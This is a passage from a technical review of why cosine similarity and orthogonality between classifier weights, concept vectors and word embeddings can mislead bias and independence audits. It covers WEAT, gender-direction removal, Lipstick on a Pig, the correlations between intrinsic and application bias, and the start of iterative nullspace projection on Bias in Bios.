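| (0.6, −0.1, 0.79) | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.6 | 0.28 |
| (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.6 | −0.28 |
| (−0.6, 0.1, 0.79) | −0.6 | −0.28 |

An image's classifier score is equally likely to be 0.28 or −0.28, whatever its concept score. The classifier gives weight to the concept's direction, but the second entry of the representation varies in a way that cancels the effect. Teneggi and Sulam's general construction pairs points in the same way and works for cosines up to √½, or about 0.71. They need three dimensions because they require every representation to have length 1, but two are enough without that requirement.

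### The covariance between the scores

Suppose representations have two entries and follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Each entry has variance 2, and images with a high first entry tend to have a high second entry as well. The covariance between the classifier's score and the concept score is wᵀΣc, and their correlation is

r = wᵀΣc / √(wᵀΣw · cᵀΣc)

With w = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), the cosine is 0. But the covariance of the class and concept scores, wᵀΣc, is 1 and each score has variance 2, so their correlation is 0.5. An image that scores high on the concept tends to score high on the class.

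If w stays at (1, 0) and c is (1, −2), the cosine is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Multiplying Σ by c gives (2 − 2, 1 − 4) = (0, −3), so the covariance of the two scores, wᵀΣc, is 0. Gaussian scores with zero correlation are independent, so this classifier's output is independent of the concept. Judging independence by the cosine would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases.

The product to check is therefore wᵀΣc, not w·c. The two agree in general only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the entries of the representation are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Even wᵀΣc = 0 does not guarantee independence unless the distribution is Gaussian, as the sphere example shows.

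The vector Σc lists the covariance of the concept score with each entry of the representation. It serves the same purpose as the mean-difference vector for a recorded attribute, whose dot product with w is the gap in average scores. An auditor who has only a word's embedding can estimate Σ from unlabelled images and compute the cosine between w and Σc. In the example, this cosine is 0.45 for the dependent scores and 0 for the independent ones.

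### Choosing a product under which right angles mean something

Another solution is to change the space so that the ordinary cosine gives the right answer. *Whitening* multiplies every representation by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the entries uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. To produce the same scores, the weights must become Σ^(1/2)w and the concept vector Σ^(1/2)c. Their dot product is wᵀΣc, and their cosine equals the correlation between the scores.

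This works when both vectors are coefficients. A displacement v, such as a mean difference, instead becomes Σ^(−1/2)v under whitening, so the inner product of two whitened displacements u and v is uᵀΣ⁻¹v. In the example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0.5 after whitening if they are coefficients and −0.5 if they are displacements. For (1, 0) and (1, −2), the cosines are 0 and 0.76, respectively. Confusing the two kinds of vector could therefore give a cosine with the wrong sign.

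Language models raise a further problem because their training does not fully determine the geometry of their vectors. A language model has an embedding for each context and an "unembedding" for each possible next word, and the dot products between them determine the words' probabilities. Doubling the first entry of every unembedding and halving the first entry of every embedding leaves the probabilities the same but changes the cosines between unembeddings. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, therefore find it surprising that ordinary cosines between unembeddings reflect meaning at all. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* describes the same freedom in attention layers, where a change to the "key" vectors can cancel a change to the "query" vectors, so the output stays the same while the cosines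 between keys change.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed choosing an inner product to fit the concepts. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary while the other stays fixed, as gender and royalty can in "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". A *causal inner product* is zero for the vectors of any two causally separable concepts. They use uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the unembeddings across the vocabulary, which equals the ordinary dot product after whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies this product to pairs of concepts and treats values near zero as a sign of approximate separability.

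Two concepts can be separable without being statistically independent. Gender and royalty are separable, but they are statistically dependent in a collection of books that mentions men and women equally often and kings ten times as often as queens. Orthogonality under the causal inner product is closer to insensitivity to a change in the signal than to statistical independence. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that adding one concept's vector to an embedding should steer the model towards that concept without affecting its outputs for separable concepts.

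The evidence that this product is special is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) supports whitening. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into features, and found that the features made sense only after whitening the unembeddings. This judgement is partly subjective because it is illustrated with examples, such as the features for "Queen".

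Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, ran a more controlled test. They used whitening to help transfer concept vectors between languages, in 17 models and four language pairs. They also whitened with a fake covariance matrix that had the same eigenvalues as the real one but random directions. Whitening with the real matrix beat alignment without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with the fake one did so in 51.0%. Transferring concepts between languages is a different task from separating them, so this doesn't refute the causal inner product. But it suggests that whitening can help by evening out the variance, regardless of the particular directions used.

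A more direct objection is that orthogonality is too common to be informative. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality in Park and colleagues' work appears almost everywhere, including between concepts that shouldn't be orthogonal. Near-orthogonality is normal in high-dimensional spaces, and whitening can make it more common.

Jiang and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where they knew which concepts were dependent. They generated random networks of yes-or-no concepts and trained a small model to predict some concepts from others. Their theory predicts that, under some conditions on training, concepts with no connection in the network will have orthogonal vectors. But when the model had enough dimensions, connected concepts also had nearly orthogonal vectors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the vectors grow long because the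 model must predict each concept confidently from itself, while the dot products between different concepts stay small, so their cosines are close to zero. If dependent and independent concepts both have cosines near zero, the cosine cannot distinguish between them.

Embeddings can be designed so that their angles encode independence. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, prove that some embeddings preserve the conditional independence structure of a distribution. They use *partial orthogonality*, which means that two vectors are at a right angle after subtracting the part that other vectors explain. For example, "eggplant" and "tomato" might be partially orthogonal given "vegetable". But an auditor cannot assume that angles encode independence in an ordinary image classifier.

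### Testing the scores directly

Teneggi and Sulam recommend testing the scores for independence instead of inferring it from the vectors. Their marginal test checks whether Ŷ is independent of a concept score Zⱼ, and their conditional test checks whether Ŷ is independent of Zⱼ given the other concept scores. The results can differ if, for instance, the score for "dog" depends on "stick" only because photographs with sticks also tend to show tails and paws.

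Both tests work like a betting game. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets against independence:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ (1 + vₜκₜ)

Here Kₜ is the wealth after round t, vₜ is the fraction staked and κₜ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If the scores are independent, the average payoff is zero, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the tester rejects independence when the wealth reaches 20. Stronger dependence usually leads to rejection after fewer images, so concepts can also be ranked by the number of images needed.

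In the marginal test, the tester swaps the concept scores Zⱼ between two images. If Ŷ and Zⱼ are independent, the swapped pairs (Ŷ, Zⱼ) are as likely as the real ones. The tester uses earlier images to fit a function that tends to be higher for real pairs than for swapped ones, and the payoff depends on how much higher it is for the new images. The conditional test keeps Ŷ and the other concept scores but replaces Zⱼ with a random draw from its estimated distribution given those concept scores.

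The fitted function comes from a kernel, a measure of similarity between data points. In trials on artificial data, a linear kernel almost never detected the conditional dependence that Teneggi and Sulam had built in. An RBF kernel did detect it, and they used RBF kernels for real images.

For a sensitive attribute, the marginal test matches demographic parity more closely than the conditional test. A classifier that depends on gender through hairstyle could pass a conditional test if hairstyle is one of the other concepts the test conditions on.

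The main experiment tested eight vision-language models on Animals with Attributes 2, a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 species. Each classifier's weights were the model's encoding of the phrase "A photo of a" followed by the species. For each of the ten species the models classified best, Teneggi and Sulam tested 20 attributes, ten present in the species and ten absent. They repeated each test 100 times, using up to 400 images for marginal dependence and up to 800 for conditional dependence. To limit false discoveries among the 20 attributes, they required a wealth of 400 for the first rejection, 200 for the second, and so on.

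They compared the tests with a concept bottleneck model, which replaces the original classifier with a linear one that sees only the concept scores. The table gives averages over the models. Agreement measures how similarly different models rank the attributes, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column gives the share of the ten top-ranked attributes that are present in the species.

| Method | Accuracy of the classifier | Agreement between models | Top ten that are present |
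|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal test | 99.5% | 0.50 | 65% |
| Conditional test | 99.5% | 0.46 | 57% |
| Concept bottleneck | 95.1% | 0.36 | 53% |

The tests leave the original classifier in place, which explains their advantage in accuracy. The results in the last column are less impressive, because a random ranking would score 50%. That column is also an imperfect standard, because a good classifier may well depend on absent attributes. Giraffes have no stripes, for example, but a low score for "stripes" helps to distinguish a giraffe from a zebra. The marginal test rejected independence for most attributes, including absent ones, but conditional independence was harder to reject.

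On Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs of ten easily distinguished classes such as churches and golf balls, agreement between models was 0.51 for the marginal test, 0.54 for the conditional test and 0.45 for the concept bottleneck. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which were about 0.2. A third test, for predictions on single images, did much better on photographs of birds, with an F1 score (which combines missed concepts and false alarms) of 0.93 when it accounted for one or two other concepts. However, it used human labels for the bird concepts, so the result is weak evidence about concept vectors obtained from text.

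Teneggi and Sulam do not compare their test results with the cosines between weights and concept vectors. The lemma proves that the cosine can mislead, but the experiments don't show how often it does so for real images. The tests may also fail to reject independence only because there were too few images, and the conditional test requires a good estimate of how the concept scores vary together. Both tests check for dependence on the concept score, which may differ from the concept itself. If the model's vector for "woman" is a poor guide to who is a woman, the classifier could be independent of the score and still depend on gender. An auditor who has gender labels can avoid this problem by testing the classifier's output against them.

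### Orthogonal concept vectors for faces

Some researchers still treat a small cosine as evidence of independence. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) write that cosines near 0 between two concept vectors "suggest orthogonality and independence". They wanted to separate concepts, such as beards and neckties, that tend to occur together in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

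They began with vectors fitted to the labels of each concept separately. With labels coded 1 and −1, their method gives half the mean difference between images with and without the concept. The cosines between these vectors largely mirrored the correlations in the data. "Beard" and "mustache" pointed in similar directions, while "mustache" and "makeup" pointed in opposite ones. Erogullari and colleagues then adjusted all 40 vectors together, adding a penalty to the fitting loss:

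‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is a concept vector, so CCᵀ contains their pairwise cosines if the vectors have length 1. The penalty is zero when all the vectors are orthogonal to each other. To check that the vectors still represented their concepts, Erogullari and colleagues measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it.

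After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perfectly orthogonal, and the average AUROC had changed little. Among individual concepts, the AUROC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". A very heavy penalty sharply reduced the average AUROC because it produced orthogonal vectors that no longer matched their concepts.

The new vectors were also better for editing images. Adding the original "necktie" vector to an image generator's internal representation gave people neckties, but also mustaches and eyeglasses. Adding the orthogonal vector gave them neckties with little other change. These were selected examples, but a second experiment measured the effect on accuracy. Erogullari and colleagues printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a hair-colour classifier would learn to rely on it. They also made a white box appear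 more often alongside the timestamp. Subtracting the original timestamp vector from the classifier's activations helped slightly when every test image had a timestamp, but considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. Subtracting the orthogonal vector worked well on both sets of images.

If the "necktie" and "mustache" vectors are orthogonal, adding the "necktie" vector leaves the "mustache" score unchanged, so orthogonality is the right property for this kind of intervention. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use a similar penalty for language models and limit their claim to such interventions. They prove an upper bound on the average mismatch between the intended and actual effects of changing a feature, and this bound falls as the squared dot products between features get smaller. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" in an arithmetic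 problem with one for "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still got the right answer.

But neither the cosines nor the AUROC in Erogullari and colleagues' study measures whether the concept scores are independent, and a high AUROC for two correlated concepts is evidence that their scores are dependent. Suppose that 1,000 photographs show 500 men and 500 women, and that 100 of the men and none of the women wear neckties. If a threshold on the "male" score identifies the men perfectly and a threshold on the "necktie" score identifies the necktie wearers perfectly, then all 100 photographs above the necktie threshold are also above the male threshold, whatever the angle between the vectors. If the scores were independent, only about half of them would be.

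The penalty changes the vectors but not the photographs or their representations. Before the adjustment, the cosines gave some indication of which concepts occurred together in the data. Afterwards, they were close to zero even for concepts that still occurred together. Erogullari and colleagues could have checked for independence by calculating the correlations between concept scores on new photographs, or by applying the marginal test to each pair of scores.

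## Word vectors and the gender direction

Researchers were making word vectors orthogonal to a vector for gender nine years before Erogullari and colleagues adjusted their concept vectors. A word vector, or word embedding, represents a word and is learned by an algorithm from the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors that the word2vec algorithm had learned from Google News articles. Each vector had 300 entries, and they scaled it to length 1. The title's analogy came from subtracting these vectors, since the difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

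### A direction from ten pairs of words

Bolukbasi and colleagues started with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she/he, woman/man and Mary/John. The difference vectors for these pairs are not parallel, partly because words have other meanings ("man" is also a verb). For each pair, the researchers took the vectors from the midpoint to each word. The first principal component of these vectors explained much more of their variation than any other component, so they used it as the gender direction, g.

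They defined the *Direct Bias* of a set N of words that ought to be neutral as

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

where the sum runs over the words w in N. With c = 1, this is the average absolute cosine with the gender direction. With c = 0, every word that overlaps with g at all counts as 1, however small the overlap.

For 327 occupations, Direct Bias with c = 1 was 0.08. This is less than twice the level expected by chance, since the average absolute cosine between random directions in 300 dimensions is about 0.046. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the result as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but it is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

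The occupations with the highest scores are better evidence. The most female were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and the most male were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". Ten crowd workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions between "she" and "he". The positions also had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those from vectors trained on different text with a different algorithm, GloVe.

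### Removing the direction

To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted each neutral word's component along g and scaled the result back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

If g is (1, 0) and a word has the vector (0.28, 0.96), subtracting the gender component leaves (0, 0.96), and scaling to unit length gives (0, 1). The word's cosine with g falls from 0.28 to 0. A further step adjusts pairs such as grandmother/grandfather so that the two words differ only along g. Every neutral word, such as "babysit", is then equally similar to both.

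The researchers tested the result on analogies. A program searched for pairs of words whose difference had a high cosine with the difference between "she" and "he", and ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150. Of the analogies from the original vectors, 19% were considered stereotyped by at least half of the workers, compared with 6% of those from the adjusted vectors. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". The vectors remained about as useful as before, with scores changing from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1 on two tests of word similarity and staying at 57.0 on a test of analogies.

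The subtraction makes Direct Bias zero for any choice of g, so this measure cannot be used to test whether the procedure worked. Bolukbasi and colleagues also described *indirect* bias between neutral words. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. After the adjustment, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations closest to "softball". They presented this as a promising example and did not measure indirect bias across the vocabulary.

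### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, proposed a measure that needs no principal component. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with categories. Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses four lists of words. Two are lists of targets, X and Y, such as mathematical and artistic words. The other two are lists of attributes, A and B, such as male and female words. The score of a single word w is

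s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that the word is more similar to the words in A. The *effect size* compares the two lists of targets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y

To test statistical significance, the researcher repeatedly splits the target words at random into two equal-sized lists and counts how often these lists differ by more than the real ones.

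Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) from the web. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (effect size 1.81). Relative to female words, male words were closer to mathematics than to the arts (1.06) and closer to science than to the arts (1.24). A related score for 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among US workers in each occupation. This is good evidence that the vectors encode real employment patterns, but it does not show how a hiring system would use them. Caliskan and colleagues also warn against comparing their effect sizes with those from psychology, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words, not people.

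WEAT and Direct Bias look different, but both depend on a cosine with a gender vector. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, show this by scaling every attribute vector to length 1 and averaging each list. If the averages are â and b̂, then

s(w, A, B) = w · (â − b̂) / ‖w‖ = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

A word's score is therefore its cosine with a mean-difference vector, multiplied by that vector's length. Suppose the male list contains one word, with vector (0.8, 0.6), and the female list contains one, with vector (0.6, 0.8). The target word (1, 0) has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with them, so its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The difference vector is (0.2, −0.2), which has length 0.28 and a cosine of 0.71 with the target. Multiplying 0.71 by 0.28 also gives 0.2.

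The same algebra applies to the targets. If x̂ and ŷ are the averages of the two target lists, again with every word vector scaled to length 1 before averaging, the numerator of the effect size is (x̂ − ŷ) · (â − b̂). An effect size of zero therefore means that the difference between the target averages, for example of mathematical and artistic words, is orthogonal to the difference between the attribute averages, for example of male and female words.

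### Which scores are comparable, and which can miss a bias

Schröder and colleagues propose two requirements for a bias score. *Comparability* means that the highest and lowest possible scores do not depend on the attribute vectors. Without it, a score of 0.2 could be close to the maximum in one model and far below it in another. *Trustworthiness* means that the score takes its "no bias" value exactly when every target word is equally similar, on average, to the attribute words of each group. None of the three scores they analyse meets both requirements.

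| Score | Comparable? | Trustworthy? | Reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT score of one word | No | Yes | The maximum is the length of â − b̂, which varies between models |
| WEAT effect size | Yes | No | Biases within a list can cancel out |
| Direct Bias | Yes | No | The principal component can miss the difference between the groups |

In the example with attribute vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), no target word can score above 0.28. If the attribute vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the maximum would be 1.41. Schröder and colleagues measured the length of the difference between the average attribute vectors in ten language models, using 25 pairs of gendered words, and reported values from 0.198 to 5.206. The top value cannot be correct under their own definition, because two averages of unit vectors can differ by at most 2. They may not have scaled the vectors to length 1.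 The algebra still shows that the maximum depends on the model, but these measurements don't reliably show how much it varies.

The effect size always lies between −2 and 2, so it is comparable in this sense, but it can be zero even when every word is biased. Suppose one target list contains "nurse" and "engineer", with scores of 0.3 and −0.3, and the other contains "librarian" and "pilot", with the same two scores. Both lists average zero, so the effect size is zero. The effect size can also exaggerate small biases. If every word in one list scores 0.01 and every word in the other scores −0.01, the effect size is 2, the same as for scores of 0.3 and −0.3. Schröder and colleagues observed a similar problem in DistilBERT, a small language model. One selection of job titles had a lower effect size than another, even though its scores separated stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically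 female ones more clearly.

Their objection to Direct Bias is that the first principal component can point in the wrong direction. Suppose there are two pairs of words in two dimensions:

| Pair | Word from group A | Word from group C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| 2 | (−1, −2) | (1, 2) |

In both pairs, the first entry is −1 for group A and 1 for group C. The second entry is larger in magnitude, but it is higher for group A in pair 1 and for group C in pair 2. The midpoint of each pair is (0, 0), so the principal component depends on the sums of the squared entries, which are 4 × 1² = 4 for the first entry and 4 × 2² = 16 for the second. The principal component is therefore (0, 1), although the difference between the groups' averages, (−2, 0), lies entirely along the first entry.

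The word (−1, 0) has a cosine of 0.45 with each word in group A and −0.45 with each word in group C. Its WEAT score is therefore 0.89, the highest possible here, but its Direct Bias is 0. The word (0, 1) has a Direct Bias of 1, the maximum, but its WEAT score is 0 because its cosines with each group's words are 0.89 and −0.89, which cancel out.

The second half of this example is less convincing than the first. Schröder and colleagues describe the word (0, 1) as equally distant from the words in each pair, but it is much closer to group A's word in pair 1 and to group C's word in pair 2. It counts as neutral only because their definition averages over the words in a group. Someone who wants a neutral word to be equally similar to "he" and "she", and also to "John" and "Mary", could reasonably consider it biased. The word (−1, 0) is biased under either definition, so the example still proves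 that Direct Bias can be zero when there is bias.

This can happen in real models. When Schröder and colleagues computed the language model BERT's gender direction from 25 word pairs, the differences within the pairs correlated weakly with one another. The principal component mainly reflected two unusual pairs, and removing them gave a direction that represented the other 23 better. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the principal component with the difference within each pair. Using several principal components may also help, but perhaps not enough. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) recounts an objection from 2020 that gender information is spread across hundreds of directions.

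### What remains after the gender component is gone

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether words lose their gender associations when their cosine with the gender direction is zero. They examined the adjusted vectors from Bolukbasi and colleagues and new vectors trained with a method called GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe concentrates gender information in the last entry of each vector, which the user can drop, and encourages the remaining entries of gender-neutral words to be orthogonal to a gender direction.

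Gonen and Goldberg labelled each word male or female by its position between "he" and "she" in the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They had an algorithm sort the adjusted vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without seeing the labels. They also trained a classifier with an RBF kernel on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Finally, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were male words and compared this number with the word's original gender score.

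| Test | Direction removed: before → after | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the gender labels | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation between neighbours and original score, all words | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

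The adjusted vectors thus still contained plenty of information about gender associations. The clustering and classification tests used only the words with the strongest associations, so the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary words. But a hiring system could also learn the most about gender from the strongly associated words.

This happens because removing one direction hardly changes the similarities between neutral words. If two words of length 1 have gender components p and q, removing these reduces their dot product by pq. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a gender component of 0.3, and their cosine is 0.6. Subtracting 0.09 and scaling the vectors back to length 1 gives a cosine of 0.51/0.91, or 0.56, so they remain close neighbours. For two occupations with the average component of 0.08, the dot product changes by only 0.006. The effect is large only for words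 that had little in common apart from gender, which may explain the "softball" example. For example, if two words have components of 0.3 and a cosine of 0.13, removing the components eliminates about two-thirds of their similarity.

After the gender direction is projected out, "nurse" may be no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier that learns from past hiring decisions to reject applications containing one of these words may also reject applications containing the others. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. Later methods remove more information by repeating the projection with new directions or by using a least-squares formula.

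WEAT still detected some gender associations after Bolukbasi and colleagues' adjustment. Gonen and Goldberg used male and female names as the gendered words and found statistically significant associations in all three tests, with p-values of 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and the arts, and 0.0467 for science and the arts. The neutral words had a Direct Bias of zero because they were orthogonal to the gender direction, but they were not orthogonal to the difference between the average male name and the average female name.

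### From embedding scores to biased applications

Word vectors cause harm only when a system uses them, so researchers need to know whether a better bias score leads to a fairer system. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked this when they wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They produced sets of word vectors with varying levels of bias, measured each set with WEAT, and used that set to train a system for a specific task. They trained hundreds of models this way.

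The researchers changed the bias in two ways. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, either sentences that supported stereotypes or sentences that contradicted them. The other moved chosen words closer together or further apart after training. Both methods could increase the bias as well as reduce it, which gave a wider range of scores. The researchers did not remove a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg's results led them to expect that doing so would improve the WEAT scores without changing how the systems behaved.

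One task was coreference resolution in English, which means working out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers tested it with WinoBias, a set of sentences in which the pronoun either fits or contradicts a stereotype about a job, such as "he" or "she" referring to a physician. The other task was detecting hate speech on Twitter in English and Spanish. The researchers compared performance on tweets aimed at men and women in English, and at women or migrants and other targets in Spanish. They measured the gaps in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

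Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared 32 combinations, using two algorithms for making word vectors, word2vec and fastText, and several WEAT word lists. If WEAT were a reliable guide to bias in applications, all of them should have shown a clear positive correlation. Only word2vec with coreference did, and those correlations were moderate. Coreference with fastText showed no significant correlation. For English hate speech, the overall data showed no relationship, but recall had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT when the researchers had moved the vectors and a moderate negative one when they had removed text. Spanish hate speech showed no positive correlation in any of the main comparisons. The researchers therefore advise measuring bias in the application itself.

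Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that intrinsic and extrinsic metrics had often measured different biases. The standard WEAT lists cover subjects such as mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs. Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from each application's own test data. For WinoBias, the targets were stereotypically male and female jobs, and the attributes were "he" and "him" versus "she" and "her". They also compared hate speech detection on tweets that sounded white and tweets that sounded African American.

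They generated 45 sets of word vectors with different levels of bias, more than twice as many as the earlier study had for each comparison. The table gives the range of rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, a score that combines the two.

| Application and bias | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with standard words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
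| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

This overturns the earlier conclusion for coreference, because WEAT can rank word vectors well if its words match the task. It also casts doubt on the earlier study's one positive finding, since word2vec and the standard lists now showed almost no correlation for coreference.

The matched lists helped much less with hate speech. Katô and Miyao expected a higher WEAT score to go with a larger gap in precision and a smaller gap in recall for race, and the reverse for gender. All eight of these correlations with matched words have the expected sign, which suggests a weak relationship, but only one is statistically significant. Katô and Miyao suggest coreference resolution resembles WEAT because it links a job to a pronoun, whereas a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful.

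The high correlations for coreference may also overstate how well WEAT would work in practice. Katô and Miyao deliberately altered the associations of these job words and their neighbours to make some sets of vectors unusually biased and others unusually unbiased. Sets that differ this much are easier to rank than ordinary ones. Even when the WEAT effect size was zero, the coreference system's F1 differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, so a score of zero does not show that the application is unbiased, despite the high correlation. Katô and Miyao therefore agree that WEAT should not replace a test of the application.

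### Cosine scores for current text embeddings

Word2vec and GloVe give a word the same vector wherever it appears. Most current systems compute a word's vector from the surrounding text, or a single vector for a whole document, but researchers still use cosine scores to test them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of recruitment, applied WEAT to two recent embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. It compared 20 job postings that emphasised traits such as assertiveness with 20 that emphasised traits such as caring for others, and found stereotypical gender associations. Because the main experiments used different models, the study treats this result as indirect evidence about the chat models in those experiments. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the more general criticism that biases in embeddings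 do not always appear in the text a model generates.

Another difficulty is that many language models' embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so almost any two have a high cosine. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found an average cosine of 0.997 between randomly chosen GPT-2 embeddings, compared with 0.192 for GloVe. If this compressed every word's score equally, WEAT's effect size would not change, because its numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor, but some word lists may be more affected than others.

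Ono and colleagues estimated the average and covariance of each model's embeddings from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They used these estimates to centre and whiten the embeddings, then ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and effect sizes rose in some cases and fell in others. These changes alone do not show that the whitened results are more accurate, but whitening also brought the cosines closer to human judgments of similarity, particularly for the models with the narrowest cones, which offers some support. However, none of the models is recent, and a better measure of similarity does not necessarily predict biased decisions better.

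Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, found a related problem in embeddings of the kind used to match people with jobs. Using 99,000 biographies from 28 professions, Yadav calculated the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each profession and treated a higher value as a sign of less bias. The average over professions was 0.776 for E5, a widely used embedding model, and 0.599 for a version trained further by knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. The difference was highly significant, but it was unstable and sometimes changed sign when Yadav subtracted the overall average from the embeddings or removed their largest principal components.

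This instability is not surprising, because the score ignores how similar biographies are within each gender. Let m and f be the average embeddings of men and women, with every biography's embedding scaled to length 1. The average cosine between men's and women's biographies is m · f, but the squared distance between the two averages is

‖m − f‖² = ‖m‖² + ‖f‖² − 2(m · f)

Here ‖m‖² is the average cosine among men's biographies, counting each biography's cosine with itself, and ‖f‖² is the same for women. Suppose both are 0.80 in the original model and 0.61 in the distilled one. With Yadav's scores of 0.776 and 0.599, the distance between m and f would fall from 0.22 to 0.15. The distilled model would have a worse score even though its average vectors for men and women are closer together. Comparing the cosines between genders with those within each gender would avoid this mistake.

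Yadav also found that an ordinary significance test can make a trivial difference look conclusive. In an early version of the analysis, Yadav treated every pair of biographies as a separate observation, with up to 290 million pairs in the largest profession, and got a p-value of about 0 for a difference of 0.0046 between two models. The pairs are not independent, because each biography appears in thousands of them. Yadav corrected this by comparing the models' scores across the 28 professions. In the corrected test, another version of E5 trained to classify pairs of documents as relevant or irrelevant did not differ significantly from the original (p = 0.218).

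## Erasing gender from biographies

Gonen and Goldberg found that removing one gender direction from word vectors left plenty of gender information in them. Researchers then asked what they would have to remove to stop any linear classifier from recovering gender. A common test case is Bias in Bios, a dataset of short online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019. Each biography is labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations, such as nurse or professor. The task is to predict the occupation from the text without using gender.

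The usual measure of unfairness is the gap in true positive rates. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses that the classifier identifies as nurses minus the corresponding share for male nurses. Researchers summarise the 28 gaps by their root mean square, so that gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap closely follows the percentage of women in an occupation.

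### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict gender, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Subtract each representation's component along w, giving z′ = z − (w · z)w. The probe now gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the changed representations and remove its direction too.
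4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

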